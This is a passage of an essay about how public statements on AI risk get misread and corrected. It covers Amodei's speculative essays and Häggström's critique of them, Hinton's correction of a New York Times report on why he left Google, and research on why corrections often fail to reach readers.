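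Amodei admits at the start that his essay consists of guesses, rather than hedging every line. He then gives plenty of detail because, he writes, a concrete vision does more for discussion than "a highly hedged and abstract one". He also asks readers to assume that powerful AI arrives fairly soon, and discusses the five to ten years after that. A reader who starts in the middle could easily mistake his guesses for a timetable.

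In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei applied the point about tone to people he calls "doomers", complaining of their "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction". Häggström asked how anyone is supposed to discuss a plan to build "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" without sounding like a science fiction nerd. The phrase comes from Amodei, who used it in 2024 to describe millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

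Häggström is right that no choice of words will make this plan sound ordinary. Amodei still has a point about exotic details. The argument that AI might cure diseases or escape control doesn't need uploaded minds, and each such detail gives readers another reason to stop listening. Bostrom made much the same choice when he set "arcane" matters aside, though Futurism still asked him about simulations. Häggström thinks Amodei fails his own test on grandiosity, because *The Adolescence of Technology* ends with a "bombastic" paragraph in which Amodei appears as a kind of superhero guiding humanity through its hardest years.

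### Hinton's correction

An author can object in public when a retelling goes wrong. On 1 May 2023, the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Hinton tweeted the same day that the reporter, Cade Metz, "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly".

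Metz's sentence about the reason was close to Hinton's own account, so Hinton was correcting an impression more than a false statement. He did it well, in a correction about as short as the claim. It appeared while other reporters were still writing their stories, and some of them quoted it, but few authors get that much attention from reporters.

Corrections often miss the people who need them. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler studied Americans' web browsing around the 2016 election and concluded in 2018 that fact-checks of fake news almost never reached the people who had read it. Those were fabricated stories on dubious websites. A scientist's reply to a national newspaper may reach more of the people who read the original story, but they too have no particular reason to look for a correction.

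Even when a correction reaches readers, it isn't always enough. Bott and colleagues describe experiments in which people read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire, and then that the closet had been empty. Many still mentioned the cylinders when asked about the cause. One explanation is that the correction leaves a gap in the story, so it helps to fill it, as Hinton did by giving his real reason for leaving Google.

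Bostrom corrected several misreadings of his paper in the comments on LessWrong, where the people who had misread him were already talking to him. To see his corrections, a reader of Futurism's headline would have had to find the LessWrong post and then the right comment.
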